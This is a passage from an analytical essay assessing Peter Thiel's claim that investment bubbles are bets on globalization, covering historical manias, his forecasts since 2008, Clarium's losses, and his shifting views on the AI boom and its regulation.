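More importantly, Mackay lived through four great British investment manias but barely mentioned them in his books. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay’s own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, found that Mackay had been one of the loudest promoters of the largest, the Railway Mania, while he was a newspaper editor in Glasgow.

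The British investment mania of the 1820s fits Thiel's argument well. Investors put about £43 million, just over a tenth of a year's national output, mostly into Latin American mines and loans to foreign governments, and the public came to regard nearly all of it as lost. The mania of the 1830s is hard to describe as a miscalculation of any kind, because investors put about £70 million into new companies, almost all of them domestic railways, and eventually earned more than government bonds would have paid.

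The Railway Mania of the 1840s ended in ruin, but for domestic reasons. Britain had about 2,000 miles of track, and Parliament approved another 8,000, of which companies built about half. The lines cost more than expected to build and run, and carried less traffic. Thiel writes that later in the century, railroads attracted speculators because they were uniting the world. Mackay's enthusiasm for railways was partly nationalist, since he expected them to give Britain an advantage over its trading rivals.

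The mania arguably left Britain with the best transport system in the world, at shareholders' expense. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber generalize from cases like this in their 2024 book *Boom*, which The Portobello Bookshop's *Boom* (2024) advertises with an endorsement from Thiel. The New Atlantis' *Are We Under-Bubbled?* summarizes their argument as saying that a few massive successes more than pay for the busts. Bayesian Investor's *Boom* (2024) finds this somewhat true, partly because Hobart and Huber redefine "bubble" in ways that help their case. Even if they are right, a bubble that benefits a country can still be a bad investment, and Thiel addresses his essay to investors.

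Thiel's examples from the 1920s are cars and radio, which promised to bring the world together. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) rose from $11 in 1924 to $114 in September 1929, when they cost 72 times earnings and paid no cash dividend. By 1932 they had fallen to under $3, a loss of over 97 percent, compared with about 88 percent for the Dow Jones index. Thiel discusses the boom and crash alongside the rise and fall of hopes for world unity, from the 1928 treaty outlawing war to the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930. Bierman, a historian of the crash, thinks the tariff was probably unimportant in October 1929, when Congress had not yet passed it.

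Thiel writes that one could hardly start a mania in the shares of a utility company, because the range of possible outcomes is too narrow. But Novel Investor's *1929 Crash* reports that electric and gas shares rose 855 percent between 1924 and September 1929, not far short of RCA's 936 percent. In Bierman's account, utilities were at the center of the crash. Holding companies and investment trusts had bought utility shares with large amounts of debt, which made the shares risky even though the business was steady. When bad news about regulation arrived that October, the shares fell, and indebted investors had to sell everything else.

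### The Great Boom

Thiel claims that more booms and bubbles occurred in the quarter century before his essay than in all earlier history. His examples, some of which overlap, are Japan, the rest of Asia, the internet, real estate, China, Web 2.0 (the internet companies of the mid-2000s), emerging markets, private equity and hedge funds.

The economic historians William Quinn and John Turner used a stricter list in their book *Boom and Bust*. To qualify, prices had to double and then halve within three years, with a large effect on the economy, according to the CFA Institute's review. Twelve bubbles qualified, and the Economic and Business History Society's review lists them. By 2007, the period Thiel describes had produced four of them (Japan, internet shares, housing and China), compared with eight in all the years before. His comparison is therefore wrong by this list, but he is right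 that bubbles had become more frequent. Quinn (2021) puts the gap between the first two major bubbles at 105 years and the average gap since 1990 at six years.

Japan is Thiel's most striking case. By 1989, he writes, Japanese shares made up almost half the value of the world's stock markets, and the land under the emperor's palace was supposedly worth more than California. The first figure is about right, since Finaeon (2026) gives Japan's share as 42 percent in 1988, up from 4 percent in 1970. Thiel argues that investors could justify such prices only by believing that Japanese companies might run the whole planet. But any large enough bubble in one country will raise that country's share of the world total, whatever buyers believe.

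For housing, he points to the cities that expected to run the world economy, such as Shanghai, Dubai, Manhattan and London. London is a good example, because Saudi royals, Russian oligarchs and Indian industrialists were buying its large houses. He attributes the wider American boom to tens of millions of people who were nearing retirement without enough savings, and for whom a house bought on credit was the last chance to get rich. In the Big Think interview *What is America’s place in the world?*, he blames the boom partly on a belief that house prices always rise, which he traces to a century of inflation. Either explanation may be right, but neither depends on investors having misjudged the odds of globalization.

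Thiel is most sympathetic to the internet boom. In March 2000 the technology-heavy Nasdaq index passed 5,000, and its exchange's listed companies were worth $6.6 trillion, about two-thirds as much as those on the New York Stock Exchange. Thiel suggests that this was in some respects "a peak of clarity", when investors and employees saw that the old economy was doomed in the long run and that the internet, whatever the risks, was the only way out. Casnocha (2008) quotes him as saying in the 2007 talk that the old economy would end in 20 or 30 years.

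Thiel shows elsewhere in the essay that investors can be right about an industry and wrong about its shares. He calls the Nasdaq at 5,000 further from equilibrium than the Dow in 1929, and notes that Google, the eventual winner, was barely noticed in early 2000. He adds in a footnote that Louisiana had become worth more than all of France, but almost none of that wealth went to the speculators of 1720. The buyers of March 2000 may have been right about the future, but they still paid too much for the wrong companies. Many of the employees who left safe jobs held stock options, which pay off if the share price rises and cost nothing further if it falls. Such an offer can tempt even people who have no fears about the old economy.

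### Choosing the cases

Thiel ties "almost every" bubble to globalization but does not count the exceptions. Quinn and Turner's list of bubbles is useful here because they did not choose it to suit his theory. The Latin American boom of the 1820s and parts of the 1720 bubble fit easily, but Britain's home railways in the 1840s and its bicycle companies in the 1890s do not. The Australian land boom of 1886 to 1893 fits only if local property counts as a bet on the world economy, which is how Thiel treats property in Manhattan.

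Very little could count against a definition that broad. In one footnote he extends globalization to outer space, reasoning that removing all barriers includes removing that one, and so counts the space boom of the 1950s and 1960s as a globalization boom. In the talk he had described the same boom as a bet on the singularity, because people supposed that whoever controlled space would bring it about. Japan and the internet also appear in both versions. If the same booms fit two different theories equally well, they cannot be strong evidence for either.

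Thiel's argument also doesn't explain why bubbles happen when they do. He says the idea of globalization is as old as the modern West, so a hopeful story about world trade has been available in every decade since 1700, including the many without a bubble. To show that such stories cause bubbles, he would have to show that they were stronger or more uncertain just before prices rose sharply.

Quinn and Turner explain their twelve cases without any such story. They argue that a bubble needs assets that are easy to trade, plenty of money and credit, and speculators. LSE's *Book Review* (2021) reports that they generally find these conditions in every episode. Their sample has a similar weakness, since it includes only bubbles and cannot show how often the same conditions existed without one. Thiel knew of such explanations. In a video for Big Think, he offered four possible reasons for the run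 of bubbles, beginning with reckless lending, weak regulation and greed.

### Large errors need large uncertainty

Thiel's best reply is that investors can make enormous mistakes only about enormously uncertain things, and that nothing has been more uncertain than how far the world would integrate. The economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi have a respectable theory that supports the first half of this reply. They argue that uncertainty about a new technology can itself raise share prices. Suppose a share will pay $1 next year and investors want a return of 10 percent. If the dividend then grows by 4 percent a year forever, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.04), or about $17. If growth is equally likely to be zero or 8 percent, average growth is still 4 percent, but the share is worth either $10 or $50, for an average of $30. If growth turns out to be zero, the price falls by two-thirds,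 which looks like a burst bubble even though investors valued the share correctly given what they knew.

This helps Thiel explain why prices rise so far, but it isn't specific to globalization, because the uncertainty could equally concern a machine, a law or a new kind of company. Frehen and colleagues found that the pattern held in 1720 for both Atlantic trade and insurance, and Thiel concedes the point in his footnote on technology.

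A fair test would start from a list of booms chosen by price alone and include quiet periods for comparison. For each company, a researcher would use only documents written before the crash to record how much of its expected business lay abroad and how much depended on new technology. Thiel's theory predicts that the companies with the most expected foreign business rose and fell furthest, even among those with similar technology and debts. The study of 1720 comes closest to this test, and its results are mixed.

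None of this would show that fear of catastrophe drove the buyers, which is supposed to set the Great Boom apart. The earlier bubbles suggest the opposite. Those of 1720 followed the return of peace, and the 1920s boom peaked soon after governments signed a treaty against war. The closest case to desperation is the 1840s, when Britain had just come out of a long depression and people like Mackay hoped that railways would provide work. But they feared unemployment, not the end of the world. If fear had driven buyers in the 1990s, internet shares should have gained on other shares whenever war looked more likely, but Thiel offers no evidence that they did.

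At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Thiel also gave a different account of why bubbles happen. According to The New Atlantis, he predicted that there would be no more bubbles for 20 years because people had become too aware of the pattern. That awareness might well stop investors who had been fooling themselves, but it would not stop those who bought because they saw no other future, since knowing about past bubbles would not give them another future to invest in.

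The older history also counts against the claim that this bubble must be the last. Thiel himself says that globalization collapsed after 1914 and did not reach its low point until 1949, after two world wars. Yet stock markets survived in Britain and the United States, and people who still had money could invest it. Thiel answers that modern weapons would make the next war different. He may be right, but the history of earlier bubbles cannot confirm it.

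## How the forecasts turned out

Events since 2008 also provide a rough test of Thiel's reasoning. It is rough because he dated few of his statements, gave almost none a probability, and made statements of different kinds. "Globalization will wane" is a plain forecast. The claim that China will lead the world economy in about 20 years if it keeps growing by 10 percent a year can be proved false only if China keeps growing that fast. "What if there are 20 nuclear powers in 2020?" is a rhetorical question, so a lower number does not refute it, but makes the danger look less urgent than he suggested.

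| Statement | Where and in what form | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Globalization will wane in the near future | Essay, forecast | Right |
| The world will become much more or much less globalized | Essay, forecast without a date | Neither |
| All of the day's bubbles will burst | Essay, forecast | Right about housing and Chinese shares, wrong about Web 2.0 |
| China will lead the world economy in about 20 years | Essay, if growth stays at 10 percent | Growth slowed |
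| Chinese shares open to outsiders will lag | Essay, forecast | Mostly right |
| Innovation threatens Microsoft, Dell, IBM, Cisco and HP, while Google and Intel innovate | Essay, judgment | Right about Google, wrong about Microsoft and Intel |
| A valuable New Defense industry should exist | Essay, if humanity survives | Partly right |
| Oil could pass $200 a barrel | Essay, if Chinese demand soars | Has not happened |
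| 20 nuclear powers in 2020 | Essay, question | Nine |
| Booms and busts for 10 or 20 years | 2007 talk, forecast | Right |
| The real boom will be one that nobody expects | 2007 talk, guess | Open |
| One company will be worth more than everything else | 2007 talk, forecast without a date | No sign of it |
| No more bubbles for 20 years | 2009 talk, forecast | Wrong |

The nine nuclear powers of 2020 were the same nine countries that Thiel had listed in 2008, counting the two he was unsure of.

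### Globalization after its peak

According to the World Bank, exports and imports together equaled about 61 percent of world output in 2008, more than double the 1970 share, but about 57 percent in 2024. Thiel noticed the change early. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, a 2015 Conversations with Tyler discussion with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said that 2007 would turn out to have been the peak year of globalization, "like maybe 1913". Cowen added that trade had grown three times as fast as world output before the financial crisis, but only about as fast as output since.

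The same figures count against the essay's claim that the world would become either much more or much less globalized. Sixteen years later, trade was within a few points of its 2008 level. Thiel's argument that investors must bet on globalization depends on a moderate level of globalization being unstable, but so far it has lasted.

Thiel had dropped the advice by 2015. He told Cowen that investors should want places and industries "levered to things other than globalization", and preferred California to New York, Texas to Virginia, and Japan to France. He observed that the retreat from globalization had not led to a world war, "at least not yet", but did not say what this meant for the essay's argument. The new advice was less of a reversal than it sounds, since California's technology companies earn much of their money abroad.

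### Which bubbles burst

American house prices fell by more than a quarter from their 2006 peak, and the Shanghai stock index lost about 70 percent in the year after October 2007. Thiel deserves only some credit for predicting these falls, because both markets were already falling when the essay appeared, and he wrote in it that bubbles had "begun to implode". Hedge funds lost heavily in 2008, but the industry now manages more than twice as much money as it did then.

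Web 2.0 never collapsed. In October 2007 Microsoft bought a small stake in Facebook at a valuation of $15 billion, which many people thought absurd. By the end of 2025 Facebook, now called Meta, was worth about a hundred times as much. Thiel was one of Facebook's largest shareholders when he made the forecast.

He also warned that the Federal Reserve's low interest rates might revive inflation. American consumer prices fell slightly in 2009, and inflation stayed low until 2021. Oil peaked at $147 a barrel in July 2008. In his footnote about $200 oil, Thiel assumed that Chinese consumption per person would reach a quarter of the American rate, and by 2024 it had reached about a fifth. His other assumption, that supply could hardly respond, was wrong. Fracking, which forces oil out of shale rock, helped raise American production from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million.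 By 2015 oil cost around $50, and Thiel told Cowen he was surprised by how far it had fallen. The price ticker on wallstreetONLINE's *Peter Thiel setzt fast genauso viel auf diese Öl-Aktie wie auf Amazon* (2026) showed oil at about $92 this November, or roughly $60 in 2008 money.

### China, technology and defense

China's economy last grew by 10 percent in 2010, and by 2024 its growth had slowed to about 5 percent. That year it was a little under two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, though larger after adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

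Thiel's distinction between China and "China" held up better. Measured in yuan, the economy grew about fivefold between 2007 and 2024, but at the end of 2025 the Shanghai index was still about a third below its 2007 peak. Control by insiders may be part of the reason, but the high starting price alone explains a lot. Thiel noted that Shanghai shares cost 62 times earnings in 2007, and buyers at that price tend to do badly in any country.

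Thiel also wondered whether the greatest Chinese companies of 2014 would be ones that were still private in 2007. In September 2014 the online retailer Alibaba went public in New York in what was then the largest stock offering in history. PetroChina, the state oil company, was worth about $1 trillion on its first day of trading in Shanghai in November 2007, but it later lost most of that value. The main exception is the internet company Tencent, whose shares foreigners could already buy in Hong Kong from 2004. Its share price rose more than fortyfold between early 2008 and the end of 2025.

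Thiel's judgments of American technology companies were less useful to an investor. Intel, one of the two companies he considered innovators, missed smartphones and then AI chips. In 2024 Nvidia, which the essay doesn't mention, replaced it in the Dow Jones index. Thiel thought innovation threatened Microsoft, which also missed smartphones but used its profits to build a cloud business and finance OpenAI. Its shares rose from about $30 in early 2008 to about $500 in September 2026, by which time Thiel owned a small stake. His scheme doesn't allow for a large company buying its way into an innovation it did not start.

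The New Defense industry looks like Thiel's best forecast. Palantir, a data analysis company he co-founded in 2003, was worth more than $400 billion at the end of 2025. Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and surveillance systems backed by his venture capital firm Founders Fund, was valued at $30.5 billion in a funding round that June. But these valuations are not evidence that either company has made a catastrophe less likely. Thiel called for "real defense" against destructive technologies, which he contrasted with an industry that keeps inventing machines to kill large numbers of people. Anduril's drone interceptors and some of Palantir's counterterrorism work fit his description of real defense, but Anduril's attack drones and Palantir's targeting software belong at least partly to the older industry he was criticizing.

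### Clarium's losses

Clients of Clarium, Thiel's hedge fund, saw the results of his judgment sooner. The fund gained about 58 percent in the first half of 2008, then lost that entire gain and finished the year down 4.5 percent. It fell another 25 percent in 2009, the best year for hedge funds in a decade, and 23 percent in 2010, according to The Independent's *The Business On... Peter Thiel, Clarium Capital Management*. *B'berg* (Spear's, 2011) put the loss from the mid-2008 peak at 65 percent for clients who stayed. Someone who had invested at the start of 2008 would have lost about 45 percent. Clarium managed $7.2 billion at its height, but about 90 percent of that was gone by early 2011, partly because clients withdrew their money.

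The Independent, citing an analysis by Bloomberg, attributed the fund's losses to poor timing and risk management on large bets, including bets on oil and US government debt. Both markets reversed sharply. Oil fell from $147 to under $40 within six months, and the yield on 10-year government bonds dropped to about 2 percent at the end of 2008 before nearly doubling in 2009. Borrowing magnified the effect of these swings. If a fund borrows $5 for every dollar its clients put in, a 10 percent fall in everything it owns costs the clients 60 percent of their money. Thiel had correctly forecast the collapse of the American housing market, but a fund with that much debt can lose most of its clients' money before a correct forecast earns a profit.

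These losses are weak evidence about whether investors should ignore the futures in which everything is lost, because the world survived and Clarium lost money on month-to-month moves in oil and bonds. They count more against a footnote in the essay about earlier failures at the hedge funds of George Soros and Julian Robertson and at Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. The usual explanation for those failures was tactical blunders and weak risk controls, but Thiel thought the real trouble was that the funds "were not 'macro' enough". Clarium was about as macro as a fund can be, and the usual explanation fits its losses well.

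His Facebook investment depended much less on timing, because a stake in a private company has no daily price and no lender can force a sale after a bad month. The essay had told readers that they could hardly make this kind of investment. Thiel put in $500,000 in 2004 and sold most of his shares in 2012 for about $1 billion. He still sold early, as the shares traded at more than 15 times their IPO price by the end of 2025.

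### The AI boom

Thiel's 2007 forecast of 10 or 20 years of booms and busts contradicts his 2009 forecast of 20 years without a bubble. The earlier forecast was much more accurate. For example, Bitcoin rose from under $1,000 to almost $20,000 during 2017 and lost about four-fifths of its value the following year.

In the 2007 talk, Thiel also guessed which boom would turn out to be the real one. He went through Japan, the internet, financial engineering, emerging markets and outer space, then said it would probably be "none of the above" and something people were not expecting. AI was not on his list of past booms, but his listeners had come to hear about it, so it hardly counts as unexpected. The method did surprise most of them, since few people in 2007 thought that training a program to predict text would produce anything close to human abilities.

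This boom has large revenues behind it. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) reported from a securities filing that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and made an operating loss of $567 million. It had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Revenue grew by 47 percent over the previous quarter, so the commitments could soon look reasonable, but they could also ruin the company if growth stops. Britain's railway companies suffered in a similar way in the 1840s after building for traffic that did not come.

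AI has come much further than Thiel's audience had reason to expect by now. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial and deliberate slowdown. Previously the most bullish of them had given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. If they are correct,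 Thiel's 20 years will have been about right.

No single company has won so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. If that continues, an investor who spreads her money across the industry will do much better than the talk implied.

Thiel made early bets of the kind he recommended in the talk. He was among the first investors in DeepMind, the London laboratory that now builds Google's Gemini models, and in 2015 he joined others in pledging money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported £400 million, so its early backers made a good profit but gave up any direct share in what it became. Thiel does not consider in the talk that even an investor who finds the right company at the start may have to sell it long before the boom.

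### Thiel's doubts about AI

While AI was improving, Thiel became best known for arguing that technology had stalled. He set out this view in "The End of the Future", a 2011 essay for National Review, though he always made an exception for computers. In the 2015 conversation with Cowen, he called AI "slightly overhyped" and had more hope for self-driving cars. He also rejected Ray Kurzweil's charts of accelerating progress because they suggest that people can sit back and watch the future arrive. When he spoke to Cowen again, in Conversations with Tyler (2024), he expected AI to be harder on people who are good at mathematics than on those who are good with words, a forecast that this autumn's proofs seem to support.

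New Savanna's *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes at length from an interview Thiel gave the New York Times that June. Thiel said AI was more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society. As a placeholder, he compared it to the internet in the late 1990s, which he thought had added perhaps 1 percentage point a year to economic growth for 10 or 15 years. After 15 years, that would make the economy about 16 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. This is a large effect for one technology, but far smaller than "the biggest boom ever" that he had said a successful singularity would bring. He was not sure it would be enough to end the stagnation.

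By December 2025 Thiel expected the boom to continue. In The Spectator's *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’* (2025), he said the term had long been a buzzword to him, and that replacing "AI" with "computers" throughout a 2016 White House report would have changed nothing. Then, in 2022, language models appeared that could pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. He said people had treated that test as the definition of AI for 70 years but had forgotten about it in the decade before machines could pass it. He thought companies would be spending too much if returns on chips and data centers fell, as returns on fiber-optic cable had in the 1990s. If returns stayed high, demand for power and capital could push up inflation and interest rates.

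Thiel disliked much about AI. He thought it would replace workers more often than it helped them, and that a few big companies might take most of the profits. But he argued that if society had no other source of growth, "we would be out of our minds not to take it". This reasoning resembles the essay's, since both rely mainly on the lack of a good alternative. The alternative in 2025, a stagnant economy with a large budget deficit, was milder than the one in 2008, which was the end of capitalism. People can live through stagnation and still use their money, so they have reason to ask how risky the bet on AI is.

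Thiel has spent much of 2026 attacking those who want to limit that risk. *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in a September interview he called Pope Leo XIV a "useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that Americans might listen to the pope's call for regulation but China's leaders would not. He had made almost the same point to Reason in 2007 about giving up dangerous technologies. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) describes two closed lectures in Nashville, part of a series on the Antichrist, in which Thiel presented AI regulation as a step toward "one world government". He also said that effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety research, had "brainwashed" many people who work on AI.

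In 2007 Thiel was giving money to an institute that worried about unfriendly AI, and now he opposes some of the people building the technology. Tuddenham notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to deliberately slow down so that safety work could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Their support for a slowdown weakens Thiel's case that calls for restraint come from outsiders who want to be popular. It does not address his point about China, since a slowdown that only American companies observe could leave Chinese ones ahead.

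Thiel's disclosed investments are more favorable to AI than his interviews. According to *Peter Thiel Sold Every Utility Stock He Owned* (Phillips, 2026), his fund Thiel Macro held $460.2 million of American-listed shares on September 30, 2026. A new $161 million stake in a fund of semiconductor companies made up 35 percent of that total, and most of the rest was in Amazon, an Argentine oil producer and the power company Vistra. Judging by the amounts, he paid for the chip fund by selling four electric and gas utilities, the kind of business in which he once said nobody could start a mania. By mid-November the chip fund had fallen 23 percent and the utilities had risen 7 to 12 percent. The filing shows only what Thiel Macro held on September 30, so he may have sold the chip fund before it fell.
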